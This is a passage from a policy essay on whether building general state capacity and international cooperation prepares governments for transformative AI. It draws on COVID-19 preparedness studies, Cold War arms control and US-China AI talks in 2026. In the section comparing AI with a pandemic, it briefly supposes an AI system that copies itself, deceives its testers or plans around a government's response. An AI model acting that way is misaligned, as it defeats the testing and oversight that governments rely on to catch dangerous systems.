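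Vaintrob acknowledges that a rival government may also see rapid official use of AI as a threat and hurry to match it. Vaintrob suggests putting less emphasis on military uses and looking for uses that benefit several countries, which might help a little. But most federal AI contracts belong to the Department of Defense, and that wouldn't reassure a rival.

### Too slow, captured or unused

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption also supports an objection to their plan. If capacity takes years to build and transformative AI comes sooner, it will arrive too late. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will start to improve itself repeatedly within 12 to 24 months. The House bill would not fund the centre until 2027, and a civil-service reform might take eight years.

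This objection mostly doesn't apply to quick measures. Companies could begin sending reports within months of a rule. IFP notes that other agencies could immediately lend the centre staff or pay it to test models, though this wouldn't be enough to run even the limited version. Vaintrob proposes teams of AI experts outside government who could join an agency in an emergency, and backstops, such as independent auditors and institutions in other countries, in case the federal government becomes largely ineffective. Watney likewise suggests building technical bodies outside government and attaching them to it later. The objection still applies to slow general reform, which depends on the transition being long or coming late.

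The next worry is capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. The American centre describes itself as industry's main point of contact in the government, and it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run or commission from firms they choose. Hiring from AI companies brings in expertise, but the people hired may hope to return to the industry.

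A weak regulator is also easy to capture, because it has to believe what companies tell it. In-house experts can check those claims and, Vaintrob adds, help the government avoid depending on one supplier. Vaintrob would also separate the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. Watney would add independent auditors and an impartial body to investigate AI accidents, as one already does for plane crashes. These are sensible protections against companies, but the centre's recent troubles come at least as much from politicians. A reader of a shorter article by Bullock (2026) made a similar complaint, pointing to a Supreme Court ruling in June that ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission. The reader thought it would be hard to build up expert staff where the president can fire everyone at the top.

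A government's option to act on AI is worthless if nobody uses it. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. In the invented example of an AI emergency, leaders' willingness to act was the weakest factor, and better testing barely improved the result.

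The best reply is a rule that takes effect automatically when a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could require outside testing of any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules as a way to stay flexible, but the rules also remove the need for a vote during the crisis. Congress still has to pass the rule beforehand, and someone has to measure the score honestly. Where that fails, states may act instead, as California and New York have by requiring developers to publish their safety policies. This is one reason Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws.

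### Housing, energy and permits

Watney's role at Coefficient Giving also covers its Abundance and Growth Fund. The "abundance agenda" aims to make it easier to build homes, power lines and other useful things, often by shortening the permit process. Watney includes this work in the case for preparing for AI, so it is a good test of how broadly the idea of general capacity applies.

Work on state capacity is said to prepare for transformative AI partly by building useful contacts and knowledge. Someone who works with a congressional aide on visas may need the same aide a year later for a different law, and someone who understands permits for power lines will understand what delays data centres. This surely happens sometimes, but a donor who wants contacts in Congress for AI policy could fund AI policy work and would meet more of the right people.

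State capacity reforms could also affect political support for AI rules. Watney thinks a lasting coalition for such rules may need to offer reforms that visibly improve people's lives, because voters won't accept data centres on the vague promise that AI will cure cancer. Cheaper homes and electricity could be part of that offer. But including them could also tie AI policy to bitter local fights over building and weaken the bipartisan support Watney wants.

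The economic link is the strongest. If AI makes analysis and software cheap, then land, power and official approval will limit what people can do with them. For example, researchers might use AI to find thousands of promising drugs while clinical trials stay as slow as before. Reform in these areas would then help people benefit from AI, which is part of a good transition, broadly defined. It wouldn't by itself help a government notice a dangerous model or decide what to do about one.

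Improving state capacity could also make the AI transition more dangerous. Faster permits for power plants and power lines would let AI companies build data centres sooner, speeding up AI development and leaving less time to prepare. Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast should count that against permitting reform. Housing reform is less likely to affect the transition, for better or worse, because the local officials who approve blocks of flats are unlikely to be in charge during an AI emergency.

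Watney observes that good outcomes go together, so a government that can respond quickly to new cyberattacks is also more likely to have streamlined its drug trials. That may be true, but good leadership might cause both, in which case streamlining drug trials would not improve the response to cyberattacks.

Evidence of a real effect would have to show that reform in one area changed decisions in another. American states could provide a test, because they reform permitting at different times and some also pass AI laws. Experts could grade the AI laws for clarity and enforceability without knowing which state wrote each one. If permitting reform builds general competence, a state's grades should improve after the reform relative to the grades of states that haven't reformed yet. Simply comparing states that reformed with those that didn't wouldn't be enough, because well-run states are probably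 better at both reforming permitting and writing AI laws.

A government could choose by lottery which offices reform their hiring and procurement first, then put all of them through the same simulated AI emergency. Observers could record how long each office took to find someone who understood the problem, and whether anyone carried out its decision. The pandemic is a real emergency to study, but the exercise could include difficulties specific to AI, such as a model that only its developer can inspect.

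The next release of a model as capable as Mythos would allow an easier test. Researchers could rank agencies beforehand by how quickly they normally hire, buy software and issue permits, then record how many days each agency takes to get access to the model and start repairing its own systems. If fast hiring and buying predicted a fast response but fast permitting didn't, a donor could still fund permitting reform to make homes and electricity cheaper, but shouldn't count AI as a reason to fund it.

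## What COVID-19 showed about general preparedness

Nobody has yet ranked agencies before an AI emergency and then watched how they coped, but COVID-19 allowed a similar test. On 24 October 2019, about ten weeks before China reported the first cases, researchers published scores for how well almost every country could handle an epidemic. If general preparedness helps governments cope with a shock, countries with high scores should have lost fewer people.

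### The scores and the first results

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, produced the Global Health Security Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, keeping to international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and public confidence in government. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI warned that no country was fully prepared. Fewer than 5% of countries appeared to require a yearly test of their emergency operations centres.

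Goldschmidt (2022) records in *The Global Health Security Index* that the United States ranked first, with a score of 83.5, and Britain second, with 77.9. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts American excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal times) at 1.13 million over 2020 and 2021. That is about 179 per 100,000 people, close to the rate in Brazil.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first papers to compare countries' preparedness scores with their COVID-19 deaths. It used the Global Health Security index and the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The correlation with deaths per million was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO assessment. Countries with higher scores therefore tended to record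 *more* deaths, whereas a useful index should have produced a negative correlation. Both correlations were also weak. Squaring them suggests that the scores accounted for only about 10% and 14% of the variation in death rates between countries.

Age explained much of this pattern. Rich countries score well and have many old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. Each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths per million, and once Haider and colleagues adjusted for age, neither score predicted deaths. The early figures therefore gave no reason to think preparedness did harm, but they didn't show that it helped.

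### The study of 177 countries

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, in *The Lancet*) compared countries more carefully. It used estimates of infections and deaths from January 2020 to September 2021, corrected for under-reporting, and looked separately at the infection rate and the infection-fatality ratio. The infection rate shows how well a country stopped the virus spreading, and the infection-fatality ratio is the share of infected people who died.

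They then standardised both outcomes by estimating what each country's figures would have been if it had matched the world average on factors that governments can't quickly change. For infections, these factors included the season, altitude, crowding, national income and likely past exposure to related viruses. For fatality, they included age, income, body weight, smoking and air pollution. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences in fatality. Without standardisation, Japan would look worse than it should, and Zambia would look better than it should.

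Finally, Bollyky and colleagues compared the standardised infection and fatality rates with 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, drawn from the Global Health Security Index, the WHO assessment and their components. None had a meaningful association with either rate, and nor did seven measures of healthcare capacity. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low standardised rates of both, and they concluded that a high score had been neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

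Trust was more closely related to infections. The last column below shows how many fewer infections the world might have had if every country had reached at least Denmark's level of trust, which is higher than in about three-quarters of the countries measured. This estimate assumes that trust caused the difference.

| Kind of trust | Share of variation in infections explained | Possible reduction in infections | Uncertainty range |
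|---|---|---|---|
| In government | 7.4% | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
| Between people | 16.5% | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

The two reductions can't be added together, because the kinds of trust overlap and the model treats them separately. Less corruption was also associated with fewer infections, though the link was smaller. In richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, all three conditions were associated with higher vaccination. None of them was clearly linked to the chance that an infected person would die.

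Bollyky and colleagues also found a result that is awkward for the civil-service reformer. Neither "government effectiveness" (how people perceive the quality of public services) nor "state fragility" (a government's inability to provide basic services and cope with shocks) had a statistically significant association with infections or fatality.

### The case for the indices

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that critics dismissed the indices too easily. Their first objection is that a country with good laboratories and death registers will find more of its COVID-19 deaths, so better preparation can make its record look worse.

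*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After adjusting for income, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more recorded deaths in the first 100 days of a country's epidemic. After correcting for unrecorded deaths as well, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, with 16% fewer. Only the 16% figure was clearly distinguishable from no effect.

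Stoto and colleagues also object to judging a response by one total at one date. A country might do badly before vaccines and well afterwards, or limit deaths but do terrible harm to schools and jobs. Goldschmidt's comparison of 20 European countries shows how much the date can matter. The correlation between the index and COVID-19 death rates was +0.52 in July 2020, had disappeared by the end of that year, and was −0.71 by the end of 2021. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia went from being among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 to being among the five with the highest a year later. Anyone who copied their policies in the first summer would have been following countries that the virus had not yet hit hard.

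*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable result for the index. The study divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as American rates would produce. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. After allowing for income, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

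This answers the early studies, but it doesn't overturn the *Lancet* paper by Bollyky and colleagues, which had also corrected for age and under-reporting. Both papers relied on estimates from the same research institute, but the *Lancet* paper analyzed infections and fatality separately and adjusted for more background conditions, such as altitude and body weight. Because the link depends on such choices, it is a poor basis for a large grant.

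There are other reasons for caution. The result didn't hold when the 2023 team used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Where death registers are poor, all such estimates come partly from models, so the correlation may reflect a model's assumptions. The main analysis also used the index's 2021 scores, which provide a weaker test than scores published before the pandemic. Some of the researchers worked for NTI, which helps publish the index, according to the GHS Index website. This is a reason to seek independent confirmation, but not to dismiss the correction for age.

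National wealth may explain much of the link. In Goldschmidt's European comparison, income per person predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.69. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging ones. In most years neither group showed a significant relationship. These results suggest that the score partly reflects a country's wealth and stability, which a preparedness grant can't provide. They don't prove that preparedness was useless, because splitting a small sample makes real effects harder to detect.

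*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which examined deaths. Seven found more deaths in countries that scored higher on the index, three found fewer and three found no significant link. (These add up to 13 because one study found that the direction changed during the pandemic.) This count gives crude early studies as much weight as those that corrected for age. Of the four studies on transmission, three found that countries with higher scores did better.

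*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributes the apparent harm from preparedness largely to older populations, earlier outbreaks, misclassified deaths and oversimplified statistics. In the paper's more careful models of how deadly the disease was, the harmful effect nearly disappeared, but there was no clear protective effect either. The fairest reading of the dispute as a whole seems to be that preparedness probably didn't make things worse and may have helped somewhat, but nobody has shown that it helped much.

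### Capacity that nobody used

Stoto and colleagues also argue that the makers of the indices never meant them to predict outcomes. Governments and donors use them to find gaps, such as a missing laboratory, and to hold countries to their promises. On this view, the capacities the indices measure are necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders still have to use them and the public has to cooperate. This is a reasonable account of what the scores are for, but if we shouldn't expect them to predict outcomes, a donor can't assume that raising a country's score will improve its outcomes.

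NTI's *Risky Business* gave a similar explanation for the American failure, arguing that "capacity alone is insufficient if that capacity isn’t fully leveraged". It also pointed to weaknesses that the top ranking had hidden. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government.

An average can hide such a weakness. In an invented example, one country has a 90% chance each of having adequate laboratories, plans and hospitals, but only a 20% chance that its leaders will act. Another has a 65% chance on each of the four. The first country ranks higher because its average is 72.5%. But if a good response needs all four and they are independent, the first country's chance of success is about 15% and the second's is about 18%.

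Prasiska and colleagues contrast the United States, where the president and health experts gave conflicting advice, with South Korea and New Zealand, where leaders communicated clearly and coordinated testing and contact tracing. Leadership very likely mattered, but these examples can't show how much, because people chose them after seeing the results and New Zealand could close its borders more easily than most countries. Unless someone rates leaders before a crisis, people can attribute any outcome to the quality of leadership, which is the flaw Popper saw in Adler's theory.

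A high score on a future index of AI preparedness wouldn't show that leaders would act on their testers' warnings. A donor who funds a testing office should also ask who would receive its findings, what actions those people could order, and whether they have practised ordering them. An exercise that includes the minister who would make the decision is better evidence of readiness than a larger staff.

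### Whether more trust would have helped

The association with trust doesn't show that a programme to build trust would have reduced infections. Bollyky and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and say it wasn't designed to identify causes. Low trust between people often goes with inequality and corruption, which might have made the virus harder to control. The outbreak could also have affected trust, since the surveys date from 2017 to 2021 and some people may have answered after seeing how their government handled it.

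The best argument for a causal effect is that the mechanism makes sense. People who trust their government are more likely to follow its advice, and people who trust one another may be more willing to make sacrifices if they expect their neighbours to do the same. Surveys during earlier outbreaks of Ebola and swine flu linked trust in government to distancing, handwashing and vaccination. Bollyky and colleagues also argue that governments can build trust during a crisis. In Liberia's Ebola epidemic, for example, officials trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and look for cases. But their calculation assumes a much larger change than such a campaign, with trust across whole societies rising to Denmark's level.

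Public trust might also matter less in an AI emergency. Controlling the virus required billions of people to change how they lived, whereas stopping the release of a dangerous model might require a few officials and one company to act. Trust among neighbours could then matter less than trust between governments or between a regulator and a developer, neither of which the *Lancet* study measured. Public trust would matter more if people had to accept power cuts or stop using a popular service, though it would do harm if it led them to accept a bad policy.

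### How AI differs from a pandemic

During COVID-19, governments got regular feedback. They could count deaths every week, compare themselves with their neighbours and change policy before the next wave. An AI system that copied itself or deceived its testers might not give them such feedback, and a government that misjudged it might not get a second chance. The pandemic also lasted long enough for governments that responded slowly to catch up, whereas an AI emergency might be over within days.

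Health officials also knew from experience how respiratory viruses spread, and they had plans from earlier epidemics, though many of those plans proved poor. But AI experts still disagree about which dangers are most likely, so an index of AI preparedness might measure the wrong things.

Unlike an advanced AI system, the virus couldn't plan around a government's response. Many governments also want AI for economic growth or military power, whereas none hoped to benefit from the virus, so officials may be slower to restrict a dangerous model than they were to close schools. But only a few companies can build the most advanced models, and a government can find those companies far more easily than it could find every infected person.

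The pandemic also struck nearly every country, so researchers could compare 177 of them, but decisions about advanced AI may depend mainly on the United States and China. Even a strong average relationship between preparedness and success would be a poor guide to what either government would do. The United States, for example, ranked first in preparedness in 2019 but handled the pandemic worse than that ranking suggested.

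## Whether cooperation on other problems helps states agree on AI

If decisions about advanced AI depend mainly on the United States and China, the two governments may have to agree on limits that neither would accept alone. A donor with no influence over AI talks could fund joint work on an easier subject, such as disease surveillance, and hope that it makes an AI agreement more likely. The joint work might also reduce the risk of war.

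People who hope for this often speak of "building trust", but cooperation on one problem could help with another in at least four ways:

1. Each government learns that the other keeps its word.
2. Officials and scientists get to know one another.
3. An earlier agreement supplies a model for the new one, or a method of inspection.
4. Governments trade across issues, so that one gives way on AI in return for something else.

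Which grants make sense depends on how cooperation on other problems would help states agree on AI. A donor who believes in personal contacts would pay for meetings of scientists, while one who believes in borrowed methods might pay engineers to work out how inspectors could check what a data centre is doing. Trading across issues requires hardly any trust, since governments that dislike each other can still bargain.

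### Why cooperation might spread, and why it might not

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political scientist David Mitrany made the classic case that states could build peace by cooperating on practical problems. He wanted governments to set up international agencies for jobs such as running transport or controlling disease, and to give each agency only the powers its job required. He expected success at one job to create a need for cooperation on others, until countries shared so many services that war would be too disruptive.

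Ernst Haas studied a European case in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). Six countries had pooled their coal and steel industries in 1951. Haas expected businesses and trade unions to find that different transport charges and taxes distorted the shared market, and to press for common rules on those too, a process he called spillover. The six countries created a much broader economic community in 1957, but the French parliament had rejected a plan for a common European army in 1954.

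Stanley Hoffmann argued in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) that governments would share control of trade and welfare but not of matters they thought their survival depended on. By the mid-1970s Haas had also lost confidence in theories of this kind. American and Chinese leaders increasingly treat AI as a matter of national survival, so by Hoffmann's reasoning spillover would not reach it. Cooperation on other problems also seems unlikely to create pressure for agreement on AI. Sharing disease data might create a need for common rules on medical privacy, but not for limits on training the largest AI models.

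In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd explains how trust could grow without such pressure. Two governments may both want to cooperate but hold back because each fears the other means to exploit it. One can reassure the other by making a concession that a government planning to cheat would be unwilling to make. Kydd's main example is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to destroy more than twice as many medium-range missiles as the Americans did, withdrew from Afghanistan, and announced in 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by half a million troops.

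Some invented numbers show why the cost matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival would make a certain gesture 80% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 20% of the time. If the rival makes it, the chance that it is trustworthy rises to

*(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73.*

If the gesture is so cheap that an untrustworthy rival would make it 70% of the time, the chance rises only to 43%.

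A government needs more trust in its rival when it has more to lose by holding back alone. Suppose that, compared with racing, it gains 10 if both sides hold back and loses 10 if it holds back alone. It should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too, so the costly gesture would be enough. If holding back alone would lose it 90, it needs to be more than 90% sure, and the same gesture would not be nearly enough.

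Most of the cooperation that donors can fund requires states to give up little. For example, a government determined to win a race to superintelligence could still share flu samples.

George Downs and Michael Jones (2002) give another reason for doubt in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, where they argue that a state doesn't have a single reputation. It may pay its debts on time, neglect its environmental promises and cheat on arms agreements, and other states will judge it separately on each. When it breaks an agreement, they should trust it less only on agreements that become hard to keep for similar reasons and that it values no more than the one it broke. A country that misses a pollution target during a recession may well miss other expensive targets, but that gives other states little reason to expect it to break an arms agreement.

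If Downs and Jones are right, a state's good behaviour on health or forests does little to make its promises about AI believable. By the same reasoning, a broken promise about tariffs needn't ruin talks on AI. Trust can still carry over between agreements that involve similar temptations, so a state's record on secret weapons programmes would be much better evidence of whether it would keep a promise about AI than its record on vaccines.

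### Smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. From 1967 an American, Donald Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign, and doctors from both countries worked on it through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

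The smallpox campaign is probably the best example of rivals doing something enormously valuable together, but it is weak evidence that such cooperation spreads to other issues. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on medical research in 1972, but they signed agreements on space, the environment and nuclear arms in the same month, so a general improvement in relations explains the medical agreement at least as well as the smallpox campaign does.

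Meanwhile the Soviet military was turning smallpox into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, describes in *Biohazard* (1999) how its scientists used a strain that a Soviet team had brought back from India in 1967. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas record in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Zhdanov himself later chaired the scientific council that helped guide the secret work.

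The Soviet Union kept its promise to help eradicate smallpox because it wanted to stop travellers bringing the disease across its borders. A government with secret germ weapons had the same reason to keep that promise as a government without them. The vaccine shipments were therefore not evidence that Moscow would honour a ban on germ weapons, and it broke the ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its programme soon after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the military's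 responsibility in 1992.

### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has a better record because the United States and the Soviet Union gradually learned how to check on each other. In 1963 they banned the nuclear tests that each could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The agreements of 1972 relied on spy satellites, which each side promised not to obstruct, and set up a commission where officials could raise suspicions in private. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, went much further by letting each country inspect the other's bases and keep a permanent watch outside one of its missile plants.

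Later treaties borrowed these methods. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons used many of the same kinds of visit and notification, and its 2010 successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. By then both governments had inspectors with decades of practice. This is strong evidence that states can reuse a method from one agreement in the next, at least when both agreements cover the same weapons.

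Personal contacts seem to have helped too. In 1986, when official talks on a test ban had stalled, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners monitor the site. In 1988, the American and Soviet governments jointly measured explosions at each other's sites. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista (1999) traces several such contacts between scientists and concludes that they influenced Soviet policy. But Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and the sensors might have achieved nothing under a leader who didn't want an agreement.

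Quarrels over other matters could also undo progress on weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new arms treaty, which it never approved. Both countries still kept roughly to the treaty's limits for several years, because each preferred limits to an unrestricted build-up. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it refused to resume New START inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, and in 2023 it suspended its participation. The treaty expired in February 2026. Years of inspections had produced useful methods, but the cooperation between the two countries did not survive the war.

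Negotiators also couldn't easily transfer the methods to biology. By the mid-1990s, they could use the nuclear treaties and a new chemical weapons convention, which had its own inspectorate, as models. They spent six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

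Their motives may have been mixed, but the technical problem was real. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a trace and destroy it before they arrive, and the same equipment makes vaccines. A donor who hopes to reuse an inspection method has to ask whether the thing to be inspected is easy to count, like missiles, or easy to hide and to pass off as legitimate work, like bacteria.

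### The ozone layer and the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the agreement that other negotiators most wanted to copy. Governments signed a general convention in 1985 and added specific obligations in the protocol two years later. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, financial help. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

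Climate negotiators used much the same design but left out the trade restrictions. They agreed a general convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set limits only for rich countries. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted poorer countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

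Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference between the two protocols' results mainly to costs and benefits. The American government estimated that reducing ozone-damaging chemicals would eventually be worth well over $1 trillion to the United States, even if no other country took part, and would cost about $21 billion. Leading estimates put the United States' costs under Kyoto above its benefits. Copying the structure of the ozone agreement therefore couldn't give countries the same reasons to keep a climate agreement.

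The Kyoto Protocol came into force only because of a bargain across two issues, climate and trade. After the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin linked that agreement to faster progress on Kyoto, and Russia ratified the protocol later that year. But the bargain secured a commitment that Russia could meet with almost no effort, because its emissions had fallen so far since 1990.

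The ozone agreement did eventually help the climate directly. Many companies had replaced the banned chemicals with others that spare the ozone layer but trap heat. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to phase these down too, which could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Cooperation spread furthest here, where the new problem was most like the old one. Governments could use the same officials, fund and advisory panels, and much of the work involved the same companies.

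Climate cooperation between the United States and China has been too fragile to support much cooperation on other issues. China suspended its climate talks with Washington in August 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. The talks resumed after the two presidents met that November. If climate work stops whenever relations worsen, a donor can't count on it to keep AI talks going through a crisis.

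### Shared organisations and conflict

A few cases can't show how often cooperation spreads, so some researchers have looked for a pattern across many countries. In *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis counted the international organisations that each pair of states had in common in each year from 1950 to 1985. They also recorded whether the two states had a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. Pairs that shared more organisations had fewer disputes, even after the researchers adjusted for democracy, trade, alliances and relative power.

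Friendly states also join organisations together, so the pattern may arise partly because peaceful relations lead to shared membership. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 pairs of states, half friendly and half rivals, and that membership has no effect on conflict. Friendly pairs have a 1% chance of a dispute each year and rivals 5%, and friendly pairs are four times as likely to share many organisations.

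| | Share many organisations | Share few |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly pairs | 400 pairs, 4 disputes | 100 pairs, 1 dispute |
| Rival pairs | 100 pairs, 5 disputes | 400 pairs, 20 disputes |
| All pairs | 9 disputes in 500 (1.8%) | 21 disputes in 500 (4.2%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that shared membership cuts disputes by more than half. Adjusting for trade and alliances removes some of this error, because friendly states tend to trade and ally with each other, but it can't remove the effect of friendliness that nobody has measured. Russett, Oneal and Davis also found that peaceful pairs went on to share more organisations. Ignoring distance could cause the opposite error and make membership look harmful, because neighbours join many regional bodies together and have more to fight about.

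Later work suggests that the type of organisation matters more than the number. *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom, 2004) found peaceful effects mainly among organisations with well-developed institutions and a role in security. *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace* (Jon Pevehouse and Russett, 2006) found peaceful effects among organisations whose members are mostly democracies. The United States and China belong to many of the same organisations, but few are of either type.

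*Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (Bearce and Bondanella, 2007) offers some support for the idea that contact changes attitudes. It reports that states belonging to more of the same organisations gradually came to vote more alike at the United Nations. The change took years to appear, so it may come too late to help if transformative AI arrives soon.

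The statistical evidence for trading across issues is better. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) compared negotiations over military alliances from 1860 to 1945, including those that failed. Most research covers only signed treaties, so it can't show what makes agreement more likely. Poast matched similar negotiations and found that offering trade benefits substantially raised the chance of success. However, the states in these negotiations were would-be allies rather than rivals, and nobody appears to have tested whether cooperation in one field leads rivals to restrain a new technology.

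### American and Chinese talks since 2024

The most specific promise about AI that the American and Chinese governments made before this year concerned nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should stay in control of any decision to use them. The timing doesn't fit the idea that cooperation on arms control carried over to AI, because the two governments' regular nuclear talks were at a standstill. China had suspended them that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

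The two governments could make this promise partly because it required them to give up little. Neither was known to want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and neither agreed to inspections. By Kydd's reasoning, such a promise is weak evidence of trustworthiness. It may be useful mainly as a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, which later negotiators can cite and extend.

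Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They did so while relations were tense. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes American sanctions on Chinese companies over Iran and a White House memo that accused Chinese groups of stealing AI technology on an industrial scale. The former American officials whom Chow cites supported the talks because the talks would reveal China's advances and weaknesses, which is a reason to talk even to a government one doesn't trust.

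Specialists disagreed about how much the Beijing meeting had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, saw the meeting as giving discussion of AI a more pragmatic framework. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

The clearest sign that another field has affected the AI talks came in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two sides held the dialogue within their existing trade consultations, at a round that also dealt with tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Officials who had already met for several rounds of tariff talks could therefore add AI to the agenda, though it is much less clear that the trade talks had built trust between the two sides.

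Days later, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the published terms don't define an "incident". The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence.

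A near-accident may have done more than earlier cooperation to bring this about. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), recounts a CNN report that an AI chatbot used by American intelligence analysts in the spring wrongly indicated that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the error. CNN broke the story two days before the September talks. The commentary notes that neither government has connected the incident to the talks, so the link is only a guess based on the dates. The American and Soviet governments set up their first hotline in 1963 after a similar scare, the Cuban missile crisis.

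In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use the next round of talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

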